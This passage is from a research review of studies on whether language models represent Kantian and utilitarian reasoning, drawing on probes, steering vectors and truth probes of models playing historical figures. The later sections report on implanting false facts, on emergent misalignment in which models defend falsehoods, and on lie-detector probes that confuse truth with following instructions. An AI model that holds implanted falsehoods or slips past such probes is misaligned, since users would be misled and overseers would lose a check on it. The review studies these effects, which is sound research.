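Several studies have compared models' self-descriptions with their behaviour, mostly for personality traits. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on tasks from psychology. Only about 24% of the associations between a self-reported trait and a behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction found in humans, which is close to chance. Prompting models to be agreeable greatly raised their self-reported agreeableness (a coefficient of 3.95) but barely affected how often they gave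 in to a user's opinion (0.03, p = 0.67).

Broad personality traits predict specific actions rather weakly in people too. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore asked 11 models about the exact behaviour each task would test, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the answers predicted behaviour about as well as such answers do in humans, with an average correlation of 0.40 on three of the four tasks. A broad personality questionnaire predicted almost nothing, even when it was in the same conversation as the task.

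In separate conversations, the link disappeared for nine of the 11 models. The correlation for giving in to a user's opinion fell from 0.47 to −0.07. With 30 persona descriptions, the models described themselves more consistently from one conversation to the next, but none regained a link it had lost.

Most of the statements in Del Pinal and colleagues' questionnaire are closer to the broad kind, and their models answered them separately from any moral decision, which should lower confidence in the profiles. But Kocielnik and colleagues used prompts, whereas fine-tuning changes the model itself and could shape its self-description and its behaviour together. They found that the link between the two held up best where something more lasting than the conversation fixed the behaviour. The link was sometimes reversed, though. When a model reported a stronger intention to avoid bias, it tended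 to make more stereotyped associations, and this held across separate conversations.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) addresses the problem with ethical statements more directly. It turned questionnaire statements into concrete scenarios and tested 25 models on both. The models' self-reports still predicted their behaviour poorly. Some of the mismatch may be reasonable, since a model can favour taking other people's perspectives in general but advise against it when the other person's opinion is harmful.

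A better test would give the narrow models dilemmas on which the theories disagree, without naming a theory. An and Du found that the three theories pointed to different actions in only 171 of MoralChoice's 680 ambiguous scenarios. In one of the others, all three favour a police officer shooting an armed man who is threatening to kill his victim and won't drop the weapon. The theories almost certainly disagree even less often about requests for help with harassment.

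If the deontological harassment model gave Kantian verdicts on those 171 dilemmas, learned phrases would be a much less convincing explanation. An and Du's models can't settle this, because their training rewarded the verdicts directly. Del Pinal and colleagues argue that the answer matters in practice because an institution that acquires an agent advertised as utilitarian will want it to be reliably utilitarian in situations its developers didn't foresee, and a questionnaire can't guarantee that.

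### Moral stages and exam questions

Refusals and self-descriptions are full of moral language, so a change in vocabulary affects them directly. Kim, Hong and Kim (2026), in *Do Morals Guide How LLMs Think?*, looked for effects where there is usually no moral language. They wrote prompts for different stages of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's scale of moral development, which *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* also uses. People at the two lowest stages avoid punishment and pursue their own interests, those at the middle two follow social expectations and rules, and those at the top two appeal to abstract principles and universal ethics.

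Kim and colleagues used the Defining Issues Test, which asks people which considerations matter most in a moral dilemma, to check that the prompts worked. They then gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from law to physics.

The moral perspective changed the models' responses and their hidden states, the lists of numbers they compute for each piece of text at each layer. Prompts for the higher stages tended to produce more reflective problem-solving, which often went with better performance. Kim and colleagues conclude that morality shapes a model's reasoning in general, beyond its role in safety.

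Any change to a prompt alters the hidden states, so the change in them is unsurprising by itself. The more reflective answers should be compared with answers to a prompt that asks for careful thought without mentioning morality, because a description of someone who reasons from universal principles also describes a careful thinker. MMLU also includes some ethics questions, where a moral prompt could affect the answer directly.

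If a moral prompt changes how a model works through a physics problem, it has affected more than the model's moral vocabulary. But the change isn't reasoning from inside a moral tradition, because nothing in Kant or Mill bears on the speed of a falling object. A competent Kantian and utilitarian should choose the same answer.

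## Prompts, probes and steering vectors for Kantian and utilitarian reasoning

Any change to a prompt changes a model's hidden states, so comparing two instructions is more useful than testing one. If a Kantian instruction and a utilitarian one changed the hidden states in nearly the same way, most of the change would have little to do with Kant or Mill, even if the two answers sounded quite different.

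### Reading and changing hidden states

A model with about seven billion parameters typically has about 30 layers and hidden states of about 4,000 numbers each. Imagine a tiny model whose hidden state at one layer has only two numbers. A tester gives it the same dilemma three times, each time with a different instruction, and records the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins.

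| Instruction | Hidden state | Change from neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Decide and give reasons (neutral) | (1, 2) | |
| Decide as a Kantian | (5, 3) | (4, 1) |
| Decide as a utilitarian | (5, 1) | (4, −1) |

A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds a constant and converts the total into a probability:

P = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the hidden state, and training chooses the weights w and the constant b. With w = (0, 2) and b = −4, the total is 2 for the Kantian state and −2 for the utilitarian one. The probe gives an 88% probability of a Kantian instruction for the Kantian state, 12% for the utilitarian state and 50% for the neutral state.

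This probe works perfectly, and would even if the rest of the model didn't use the second number when writing its answer. A successful probe shows that the model contains the information, not that the model uses it. A probe for Kantian reasoning may also have detected something that only accompanies Kantian prompts, such as the word "duty".

To test whether a direction affects behaviour, researchers add it to the hidden states as a steering vector. They often compute this vector by subtracting the hidden state under a neutral instruction from the one under the target instruction, then averaging the differences over many prompts. In the example, this gives a Kantian vector of (4, 1). If a new dilemma with the neutral instruction produces the state (2, 2), adding the vector changes it to (6, 3), and the model continues from that state.

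Even if the answer then becomes more Kantian, the whole effect could come from something the two instructions have in common, because most of the vector's length comes from the 4, which is also in the utilitarian vector.

### Probes for five ethical frameworks

In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan trained probes on six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from ETHICS, a benchmark with separate sets for deontology, utilitarianism, virtue, justice and commonsense morality. Each probe learned to predict the benchmark's answers within one set, such as whether a behaviour shows a given character trait, so it didn't have to identify the framework.

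Xu and colleagues then tried each probe on the other sets. They reasoned that every probe should transfer about equally well if a model represented only a general difference between good and bad. In Llama 3.3 70B, the deontology probe got 67% of the virtue questions right, while the commonsense probe got 51% of the justice questions right, about chance. They concluded that models represent the frameworks in distinct but overlapping ways.

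The sets also differ in format, though. The utilitarian questions ask which of two situations is preferable, while the justice questions ask whether one situation is just, so a probe could fail to transfer for reasons unrelated to ethics. The answers may also be unbalanced. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* sampled virtue questions from the same benchmark, and 88% of them had the same answer. If the questions in the probing study were similarly lopsided, always giving the common answer would easily beat 67% and come fairly close to the 95% that a probe trained on virtue questions achieved.

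After submitting the paper, Xu and colleagues ran further checks that weaken their interpretation. They reworded the test scenarios without changing the meaning, and the probes' predictions for the two versions correlated only weakly. They also used the probe directions as steering vectors. Steering changed how often a model chose option A over option B but didn't make its ethical answers more accurate. The probes had evidently learned partly from the wording and layout of the benchmark.

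The same study tested whether disagreement between probes predicts indecision. If the deontology probe gives a probability p₁ and the utilitarian probe gives p₂, the conflict score is

C = |p₁ − p₂| × min(c₁, c₂), where cᵢ = 2 |pᵢ − 0.5|

With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the confidences c₁ and c₂ are 0.8 and 0.6, and the conflict is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Xu and colleagues had three models answer each question ten times. The models' choices varied more on questions with high conflict, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.36. Hard questions could cause both the conflict and the variation, and the researchers didn't control for difficulty, so the correlations don't show that Kantian and utilitarian reasoning compete inside the model. The prompts also didn't name the theories, so the results concern a model's default behavior, not its behavior in an assigned role.

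Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, used more uniform questions. Each asked whether an action was acceptable, given either a social rule or the effects on the people involved. In three models with seven or eight billion parameters, one direction in the hidden states tracked which framing the question used, and a separate direction tracked the verdict.

The framing probe was always right on questions built from the same templates. On 32 newly written questions it got 19 right, close to the 16 expected from guessing, while a simple keyword detector got 24. Adding the framing direction changed the model's verdicts more than twice as much as adding random directions of the same strength. But the direction didn't predict which style of reasoning a model used when the question was neutral (r = −0.06). Shi concludes that the models are sensitive to how someone asks a moral question, and explicitly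 does not claim that they have adopted a moral theory.

### Models switch theories as they reason

*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* used probes to identify the theory itself in text the models had written. GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B reasoned through 1,200 benchmark scenarios in four steps, with no theory assigned. For each step, a model judge then divided 100 points among five theories according to how much the step relied on them.

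The leading theory changed in 55 to 58% of the transitions between steps, and only 16 to 18% of the answers kept the same leading theory throughout. All three models leaned towards utilitarianism at the third step, where the prompt called for multiple perspectives, which may have led them to weigh harms and benefits. The transition figures probably exaggerate how sharply the reasoning changes, because the leading theory in a step often had only about 35 of the 100 points, so a slight shift could put another theory ahead.

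A separate experiment tested whether forbidding models to switch theories helps. Six OpenAI models gave the benchmark's answer in 60.8% of cases when they reasoned in steps and could draw on any theory, but in 53.4% when the prompt restricted them to one. This is weak evidence against assigning a theory, because the 53.4% figure averages over all five theories and the benchmark's answers mostly reflect ordinary moral judgment. A model that applied contractarianism correctly could therefore match fewer of those answers.

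The probes used the hidden state at the end of each step to predict how the judge had divided the points. Their error was 17 to 22% lower than that of a baseline that used only the step number. They did best at layer 63 of 81 in Llama and layer 17 of 81 in Qwen, but 26 of Llama's layers were almost as good. Because the model had already written the step by then, the probes may only have picked up the theory's vocabulary.

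The probes also worked best at different layers from those where the study estimated that steering would have the largest effect. So a probe that detects Kantian reasoning well may still be a poor guide to producing it.

### A rival vector as the control

Researchers usually check a steering vector by comparing it with no vector and with random vectors. Neither comparison would expose the problem with the Kantian vector (4, 1), which could beat both even if all of its effect came from the 4. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, therefore compare it with a utilitarian vector built in exactly the same way. They call this the competing-target test. (Weilun Xu also led the probing study.)

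They used three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3.5 9B, and took the situations from MoReBench and MoralChoice. The neutral instruction was to make a decision and explain it briefly. The Kantian instruction was to do the same under Kantian deontology. It had two versions, one with only the theory's name and one with MoReBench's definition as well. The utilitarian instruction had the same two versions for act utilitarianism.

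To build the vectors, Xu and Sun ran 64 situations through each model and recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, at layer 20 of 32. The Kantian vector was the average difference between the hidden states under the defined Kantian instruction and those under the neutral one. Other researchers use the same method to make persona vectors for character traits. Xu and Sun then gave the models new situations with the neutral instruction and added the vector at the last token of the prompt and at every token of the answer.

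A model judge, Qwen3.5-27B, scored every answer for both theories, regardless of the instruction or steering vector. It gave 0, 1 or 2 points each for using the theory's standard, applying it to the situation and supporting the conclusion with it. The total for each theory, divided by six, gives a score Y from 0 to 1. In Xu and Sun's checks of the judge, merely naming a theory earned no points for applying it.

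For an instruction or vector q, let ΔY(q) be the change in a score compared with the neutral instruction and no vector. The selectivity of a Kantian instruction or vector is

Sel(q) = ΔY_Kant(q) − ΔY_util(q)

and for a utilitarian one the two terms change places. Specificity compares the two vectors on the same score:

Spec(Kant) = Y_Kant(Kantian vector) − Y_Kant(utilitarian vector)

Xu and Sun calculate the utilitarian vector's specificity in the same way and report the average of the two specificities. One vector may be stronger overall, which would distort the two values in opposite directions, so averaging them removes most of this distortion.

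Here is an invented set of average scores:

| | Kantian score | Utilitarian score |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Kantian vector | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Utilitarian vector | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The Kantian vector doubles the Kantian score but also raises the utilitarian score, so its selectivity is only 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. The doubling alone would count as success in an ordinary steering study. The Kantian vector's specificity is 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.05, and the utilitarian vector's is 0.50 − 0.50 = 0, so the average specificity is 0.025. This is below the smallest useful value, which Xu and Sun set at 1/12 (about 0.083), or half a point on the six-point scale.

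### Instructions separate the reasons but vectors don't

The main experiment had only eight test situations, but Xu and Sun repeated its central comparison on 24 more. These are the results for all 32:

| Model | Selectivity of naming the theory in the prompt | Average specificity of the vectors | Identical answers under both vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.021 | 5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.90 | 0.012 | 8% |
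| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.97 | 0.001 | 33% |

The instructions raised the score for the theory they named and lowered the other one, by close to the maximum in Qwen. The two vectors moved both scores by about the same amount, and their specificity was reliably below the useful minimum in every model. Up to a third of the time, a "Kantian" and a "utilitarian" vector produced the same answer word for word, which the two instructions never did. This is the simplest evidence, because it doesn't depend on a judge.

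In one of the situations, a teacher suspects a student of cheating and can either follow the school's policy or falsify evidence. With no theory and no vector, OLMo chose the policy and appealed to fairness, due process and the harm to a possibly innocent student. The judge gave this answer 0.83 for both theories. Under the Kantian instruction, OLMo made the same choice but wrote that falsifying evidence treats the student as a means and "cannot be willed as a universal rule". That answer scored 1.00 for Kant and 0.00 for utilitarianism, so the instruction's selectivity is

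(1.00 − 0.83) − (0.00 − 0.83) = 1.00

Under either vector, the answer hardly changed and both scores stayed at 0.83.

In this example, the instruction's selectivity comes mostly from removing utilitarian reasons rather than adding Kantian ones. The Kantian answer says that nobody could will the falsifying of evidence as a universal rule but doesn't explain why, and it still got full marks. The rubric requires more than Kantian vocabulary, but a model could still satisfy it with stock Kantian claims that happen to fit the case.

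Weak vectors could explain part of the result, especially in Qwen. The largest dose in the main experiment was between a sixth and a half of the vectors' natural length, which is the length of the average difference that the instruction itself produces. When the two vectors gave identical answers in Qwen, most of those answers also matched the answer with no vector, so the vectors often had no effect. In Llama and OLMo, nearly all the identical answers differed from the answer with no vector, so both vectors had changed the answer in the same way.

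Xu and Sun also tried the steering vectors at their natural length and at twice that length. The pair's specificity reached the useful minimum only in OLMo, where it was about a sixth of the instruction's effect or less. Even in OLMo, both vectors lowered the utilitarian score, and the Kantian vector lowered it more than the utilitarian one did.

### What the two vectors share

Any two vectors can be split into a shared part s and a specific part d:

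Kantian vector = s + d, utilitarian vector = s − d

In the two-number example, s is (4, 0) and d is (0, 1). The Kantian vector's squared length is 4² + 1² = 17, of which the specific part, d, contributes 1, or about 6%. Xu and Sun found a similar share in the real models, between 5 and 8%.

To find out what the shared part represents, they recorded the hidden states under other instructions. The shared part was close in direction to the change produced by a request to apply an unnamed ethical framework, and less similar to the change produced by a paragraph of the same length about something unrelated to morality. It also appeared under instructions for virtue ethics, contractualism and contractarianism. Requests for an economic or legal perspective also had a large shared part, which was quite similar to the ethical one (a cosine of about 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means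 unrelated). So most of the "Kantian" vector seems to represent a request to apply some particular framework.

Other work on open models supports this. The workshop paper *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* examined 13 open models and found that directions for different moral systems are distinguishable but can substitute for one another in steering. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, found a similar mixture of distinct and shared directions for moral foundations such as care and loyalty.

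To test whether the method could separate two instructions at all, Xu and Sun repeated it with an optimistic and a pessimistic tone. The two tone vectors were much less similar than the ethical pair, with a cosine of 0.2 to 0.5 compared with 0.85 to 0.90. At twice its natural length, each tone vector moved the answers towards its own tone. Their specificity was between 0.22 and 0.28, about 25% to 40% of what a tone instruction achieved.

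This shows that the method can work, although tone is an easier target than moral reasoning. Optimism and pessimism are opposites, and a few words can convey either. Kantian and utilitarian reasons often support the same action and can appear in the same sentence, as they did in OLMo's answer about the student.

### No single position carries the instruction

The theory-specific part of the vectors is small, but the instruction's effect is large, so Xu and Sun looked for what the vectors were missing. To test whether averaging over 64 situations had blurred the theory, they ran the same situation with the Kantian instruction and with the neutral one, then added the exact difference between their layer-20 states to the neutral run. They also tried the exact difference between the Kantian and utilitarian states. These edits did no better than the averaged vectors. At their natural length, edits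 along the direction that separates the two theories recovered about a tenth of the instruction's selectivity, no more than a random vector as long as the ethical vectors.

They then replaced the hidden state at the last token of the prompt with its Kantian counterpart at every layer. This must reproduce the model's prediction for the first token of the answer under the Kantian instruction. But the full answer recovered at most a tenth of the instruction's selectivity, and the Kantian and utilitarian replacements often led to the same answer.

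The reason is probably that the model draws on the whole instruction throughout its answer, not just on the instruction's last token. For each new token, its attention mechanism uses the hidden states of all the earlier ones. In the edited runs, the earlier tokens still carried the neutral instruction and continued to influence the answer.

In a parallel outside ethics, *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested steering vectors for simple word tasks and found no evidence that an added vector quickly turns into a lasting representation of the task. When the researchers changed which label stood for which answer, the unsteered models adapted, but the vectors' effect didn't reverse accordingly. A vector can apparently push a model towards certain outputs without making it carry out the task, which would be surface imitation.

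The specific direction, used on its own at several times its natural length, recovered between a quarter and four-tenths of the instruction's selectivity before the answers became noticeably less coherent or accurate. Random directions of similar length recovered at most an eighth. So a local edit can favour one theory over the other to some extent, provided it leaves out the shared part.

### Local edits that do seem to work

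Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, report much better control than this. They tested three older models, Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Yi-1.5 6B, on summaries of 495 conflicts from the same Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used.

Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward units, which process the result. Yuan and colleagues looked for heads whose outputs helped predict the ETHICS answers for both deontology and utilitarianism, and for units whose weights pointed towards the word "deontology" or "utilitarianism" in the model's output vocabulary. Where the shared heads fed into different units for each theory, the researchers blocked the signal to the units for the unwanted theory.

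In Llama 2, blocking deontology raised the utilitarian share of answers from 62% to 84%, and blocking utilitarianism lowered it to 20%. Yi responded similarly. In Vicuna, blocking deontology had the opposite of the expected effect, lowering the utilitarian share from 81% to 61%, though the paper calls this a milder response.

For finer control, they extracted a utilitarian direction u and a deontological direction d from the hidden states of the blocked models. They used a technique from the analysis of brain waves. It first subtracts each group's average, then finds directions along which one group varies a lot and the other varies little. If the user wants weights of α₁ for utilitarianism and α₂ for deontology, which sum to 1, the method makes the smallest change to the hidden state h that satisfies

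k (d − u) · h = log(α₂ / α₁)

where k is a scaling constant. For example, suppose k = 1, d − u = (0, 2) and h = (6, 0.2). A request for 80% deontology requires the left side to equal log 4, or about 1.39, so h becomes (6, 0.69). The first number, which might represent what the theories share, stays the same.

With this method, Llama 2 came within five percentage points of the requested utilitarian share at all eleven settings tested, from 0 to 100%. Stating the weights in the prompt worked much less well for intermediate shares. A request for 70% utilitarianism produced 91%, and a request for 30% produced 3%. Prompting worked almost perfectly at the extremes, so this study, like Xu and Sun's, shows that a plain instruction can select a theory.

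The two studies measure very different things. Yuan and colleagues had the models begin their answers with "From a" and continue with the name of a theory. Their main measure is the probability of the first token of "utilitarianism" at that point, divided by the combined probability of the first tokens of "utilitarianism" and "deontology". It shows which name the model is about to write. Since they had picked the feed-forward units by their connection to these same names, it isn't surprising that blocking the units affected which name appeared.

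Human readers checked 100 answers each from Llama 2 and Vicuna and judged that the justification matched the named theory in 81% and 85% of cases, respectively. This is evidence that more than the label changed. But the readers saw the theory's name first, and nobody asked them whether the same justification would also have matched the other theory. According to Xu and Sun's judge, the answer about the cheating student would have matched the other theory too.

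Xu and Sun offer two explanations for the difference. First, Yuan and colleagues take their directions from a contrast between the two theories, which keeps what the theories share from dominating. Second, Yuan and colleagues score which theory an answer names, while Xu and Sun's rubric gives no credit for the name. The first explanation has limited support, because a direction between the two theories had only a modest effect when Xu and Sun tried it, even at high doses. But they added a difference between averages at a single layer, whereas Yuan and colleagues removed the averages and edited several layers. The two teams also used different models. Nobody has yet scored the answers from *Where Paths Split* with Xu and Sun's rubric, which would be the fairest comparison.

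The results may also be compatible. Once a model has written "From a utilitarian perspective", it can draw on those words for the rest of the answer just as it would on an instruction. An edit that changes only the model's choice of one word could then produce a whole paragraph of utilitarian reasons by getting the model to prompt itself.

### Stated reasons and verdicts

Both steering studies used models with 6 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by the standards of late 2026. Larger models might represent the theories more separately. Even Xu and Sun's repeated test used only 32 situations, all in English.

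They also relied on a model judge without comparing it with human experts. Scores from a second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, confirmed that the instructions separated the theories and the vectors didn't. But the two judges' Kantian scores for individual answers correlated only weakly (0.22 to 0.34), and the second judge's were 0.26 to 0.39 lower on average. The difference between instructions and vectors is large enough to hold despite this disagreement, but exactly how selective an instruction is remains uncertain.

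The scores also cover only the reasons a model writes down and, as Xu and Sun acknowledge, not its verdict in cases where the two theories conflict. In the example with the student, OLMo chose to follow the school's policy when given no theory, under the Kantian instruction and under both vectors. That was the right choice, since a Kantian and a utilitarian would presumably both reject falsifying the evidence. But a model could get a selectivity close to 1 by always picking the option it favours by default and then giving reasons from whichever theory it was prompted to use.

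## Whether a model playing a historical figure believes what it says

A model that gives Kantian reasons when instructed to be Kantian may not represent any Kantian claim as true. Belief is hard to test with moral claims because people don't agree on which ones are true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) instead used factual claims, and had models play historical figures who believed things now known to be false.

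Their 15 main roles are ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin, Ada Lovelace and Richard Nixon, and five general types, such as an Athenian chronicler. For each role, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 statements of each of several kinds. In a blog post about the study, Sturgeon and colleagues give these examples for Darwin in 1882:

| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
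| False today | The luminiferous ether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift |

(Physicists of Darwin's time thought that light needed a medium, the ether, much as sound needs air.)

The main comparison is between the two falsehoods in the top row, one about the ether and one about the Sun. If playing Darwin makes a model treat all false statements as truer, both should rise. If the role gives the model something of Darwin's outlook, the ether claim should rise relative to the Sun claim.

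### Measuring represented truth

A truth probe is a linear probe trained to tell true statements from false ones. Sturgeon and colleagues trained theirs on 800 true and 800 false statements about simple facts. They then put each statement about topics such as the ether and the Sun into a user's message and applied the probe to the hidden state at its last token.

The format of a conversation shifts all the raw scores, so the researchers also used a calibrated scale. If false statements average F and true ones average T, a statement with raw score s gets

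calibrated score = (s − F) / (T − F)

which puts the average falsehood at 0 and the average truth at 1. Suppose F is −2 and T is 3. A statement at −0.5 then has a calibrated score of 0.3, and if training raises it to −0.25, the new score is 0.35. The increase of 0.05 is called the lift.

They also used two behavioural tests. In both, they wrote a false claim into the model's first reply, as if the model had just made it. In the challenge test, the user responded, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and a model judge decided whether the model stood by the claim. In the downstream use test, the user asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. To invent an example about the ether, the user might ask whether starlight could reach us if space were completely empty.

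Both tests are adapted from work by Slocum and colleagues on false facts that researchers had implanted in models. In one example on Anthropic's alignment blog, the implanted fact was that cakes bake at 450°F. The researchers then asked the model to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at that temperature.

### From a prompt to character training

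Sturgeon and colleagues used four methods to give models historical roles. The lightest was a system prompt describing the figure's identity, period, way of speaking and limits of knowledge. Another put up to 32 questions and answers about the figure's life into the conversation, without saying who the figure was.

They also fine-tuned a separate model for each figure on 300 answers that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote in character. The questions were the same for every figure, and the printed examples are about who the speaker is, whether people can truly change, and which smell brings back memories. A model could learn Darwin's voice from answers like these without learning much about his physics.

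The most thorough method was Open Character Training, which Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, developed to shape the character of AI assistants. It has three stages, which Sturgeon and colleagues adapted as follows:

1. They write a short constitution describing the figure's voice and worldview.
2. Another model, DeepSeek V4, writes answers that follow the constitution. Training then teaches the original model to prefer these to its own out-of-character answers.
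3. They fine-tune the model on descriptions of itself written in character.

For comparison, they trained models to show emergent misalignment, in which a narrow bad habit spreads to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues first found it after training models to write insecure code. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), later researchers produced it in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports recommendations. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues point out in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that the effect is broad but uneven across questions.

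Sturgeon and colleagues trained models mainly on bad medical advice and did not ask them to play a villain. The larger model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions only 6% of the time. The researchers tested this model on false statements in 13 categories, from Holocaust denial to ordinary geography.

### Saying, defending and using a claim

With only a system prompt, Llama identified itself as the figure every time, but it took on the figure's outlook less completely. A judge rated its answers to broader questions at 59 out of 100 for being in character, compared with 87 after fine-tuning and 5 with no role. Sturgeon and colleagues found little change in what the model represented as true. They show the behavioural rates for prompting only in a chart, but they report that the model defended its claims under challenge more often as the depth of the method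 increased, so the rate for prompting was below the 14.2% for fine-tuning.

These are the results for the three kinds of training on Llama:

| Training | Lift towards "true" | Claims defended (%) | Claims used in later reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2 | 34.5 |
| Open Character Training | 0.124 | 62.3 | 70.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56 | 82 |

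After ordinary fine-tuning, falsehoods the figures would have accepted had an average calibrated score of 0.43, compared with 0.86 for truths they would have accepted. The model played the part fluently, but its hidden states still distinguished the figures' false beliefs from their true ones.

The fine-tuned Darwin usually backed down when challenged. After asserting that the ether fills all of space, he replied that he was no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. This fits the role description well, which calls Darwin modest and willing to admit uncertainty. But it is slightly odd for 1882, when a well-informed naturalist could have asked which experts the user meant. Modesty also can't explain most of the result, because the fine-tuned models defended about 65% of the true claims that their figures would have accepted, compared with 14% of the false ones.

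Emergent misalignment varied more across categories than the table suggests. Its lift of 0.28 averages only two categories, denial of historical atrocities and praise for their perpetrators, which had the largest lifts of the 13. The other lifts ranged from 0.01 to 0.16. The two behavioural rates cover all 13 categories, and the misaligned models defended false claims at high rates even in the harmless ones. Part of the 56% therefore reflects a general tendency to stand by whatever they have just written. But they didn't defend all claims equally, since the misaligned Llama defended 55% of its false claims and only 35% of true ones.

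The lift for Open Character Training is uncertain for a different reason. Elsewhere in the study, the 0.124 appears as the gap between the two kinds of falsehood, while the other two lifts are simple increases. The gap also depends heavily on the scoring method. At the layer used for emergent misalignment, it is 0.04 with the original model's probe, 0.20 with a probe retrained on the new model, and 0.39 with the original probe's direction and a recalibrated scale. All three are positive, so character training probably did move represented truth, but the exact amount deserves little weight.

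Emergent misalignment went deeper than ordinary role-play even with the same amount of training. With 7,049 examples each, a model trained to be Ada Lovelace had a lift of 0.17 and defended 3.3% of its claims, while a misaligned model had a lift of 0.44 and defended 45.8%. The content of the examples is a more plausible explanation than their number, because bad medical advice consists largely of confident falsehoods and Lovelace's conversation doesn't. But training a Qwen model on insecure code, which contains no claims about history, still produced a lift of 0.23 for denial of historical atrocities.

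Sturgeon and colleagues describe belief as having layers: saying a sentence, defending it, using it in reasoning, and representing it as true. Their results don't fit the order of the middle two, because after every kind of training the models used false claims in later reasoning more often than they defended them. A model can apparently reason from a claim that it would give up if a user objected.

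### The trace that a prompt leaves

Prompting changed the probe's scores selectively, although one of the study's headings is "Role-play is shallow". The table shows the average change in raw score at layer 30 of Llama when the system prompt assigned a historical role.

| Statements | Change in raw score |
|---|---|
| Simple truths of any period | −2.38 |
| Obvious falsehoods | −1.99 |
| False, and the figure would reject them | −1.88 |
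| Modern truths unknown to the figure | −1.73 |
| True, and the figure would accept them | −1.61 |
| False, and the figure would accept them | −0.91 |

Scores fell for every kind of statement, including true ones, so the raw scores mean little by themselves. But they fell least for falsehoods the figure would have believed. The gap between the two kinds of falsehood is 1.88 − 0.91 = 0.97 at this layer. At layer 56, which Sturgeon and colleagues use for their main comparison, the gap is 0.86, and it is positive for all 15 roles. So the prompt changes more than the words the model produces. Inside a model playing Darwin, a claim about the ether no longer registers as being as false as a claim that the Sun circles the Earth.

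The 0.86 is in raw units, so it can't be compared with the calibrated lifts of 0.05 or 0.28. For the smaller Qwen 3 8B, the gap under prompting was 0.033 on a calibrated scale, and it was positive for only nine of the 15 roles.

After prompting or ordinary fine-tuning, the trace also appears only for claims the figure would endorse. If the model had taken on Darwin's whole worldview, its score for continental drift should have fallen more than its score for natural selection, since Darwin would have rejected continental drift. Sturgeon and colleagues found lower scores for such truths only after Open Character Training. They suggest that a model can more easily represent what a figure would endorse than everything the figure would have to rule out. This comparison is looser than the main one because they couldn't match the topics as closely.

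Some of the trace isn't specific to the person. With 32 biographical examples in the conversation, the gap at layer 30 was 0.88. With facts from other figures' lives it was 0.67, and with encyclopedia-style facts on neutral subjects it was about 0.33. A biography of almost anyone from the past may be enough to make old theories look more appropriate. In Qwen, only the right figure's biography produced a positive gap. The researchers ran these controls for the biographical examples but not for the system prompt, so it is unknown how much of the 0.86 is specific to Darwin.

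The two sets of falsehoods also differ in kind. Claude's instructions specified superseded theories and mainstream errors of the period for the accepted falsehoods, and also invented historical events for the rejected ones. A model playing a role could therefore favour statements that sound like old science without distinguishing what the figure believed from what they didn't.

### What a truth probe detects in a role

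von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, give a more serious reason for caution about the trace. They had the same Llama model play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and an astronomer who follows Ptolemy. They then placed both the character's false answer and the ordinary assistant's true answer after the same role prompt, and tested whether various probes could still tell which was true.

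A probe trained on plain factual statements, much like the one Sturgeon and colleagues used, ranked a true answer above a false one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A new probe did so 98% of the time. This result supports the original study's main claim about prompting better than the study's own evidence did. While the model was playing a flat-earther, its hidden states still contained the assistant's view of the shape of the Earth, and a good enough probe could detect it.

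Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe partly on questions for which the system prompt told the model to give the wrong answer, because older probes tend to confuse truth with following instructions. In one test, the model was told to answer in square brackets, and the researchers compared a wrong answer in square brackets with a right answer in round ones. The probe trained on plain statements scored the wrong answer higher 93% of the time.

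That suggests another explanation for the selective trace. The probe may be responding partly to whether a statement fits the instruction to be Darwin, as one about the ether does and one that the Sun orbits the Earth doesn't. The 0.86 would then show that the model recognises which errors suit the role, but not that it finds them any more credible.

In a related check, Sturgeon and colleagues trained a separate probe to tell accepted falsehoods from rejected ones, and it was right 95% of the time. Its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth probe's, so the model seems to represent what a figure would endorse separately from what is true. But whether a statement fits an instruction depends on the prompt as well as the statement, so the check doesn't rule out the other explanation.

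Von Klinski and colleagues also object that the statements about topics such as the ether came from a user's message, so it is unclear whether the model would have made them itself. Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved the statements into the model's own turn, though the wording still wasn't the model's.

### From the ether to promises

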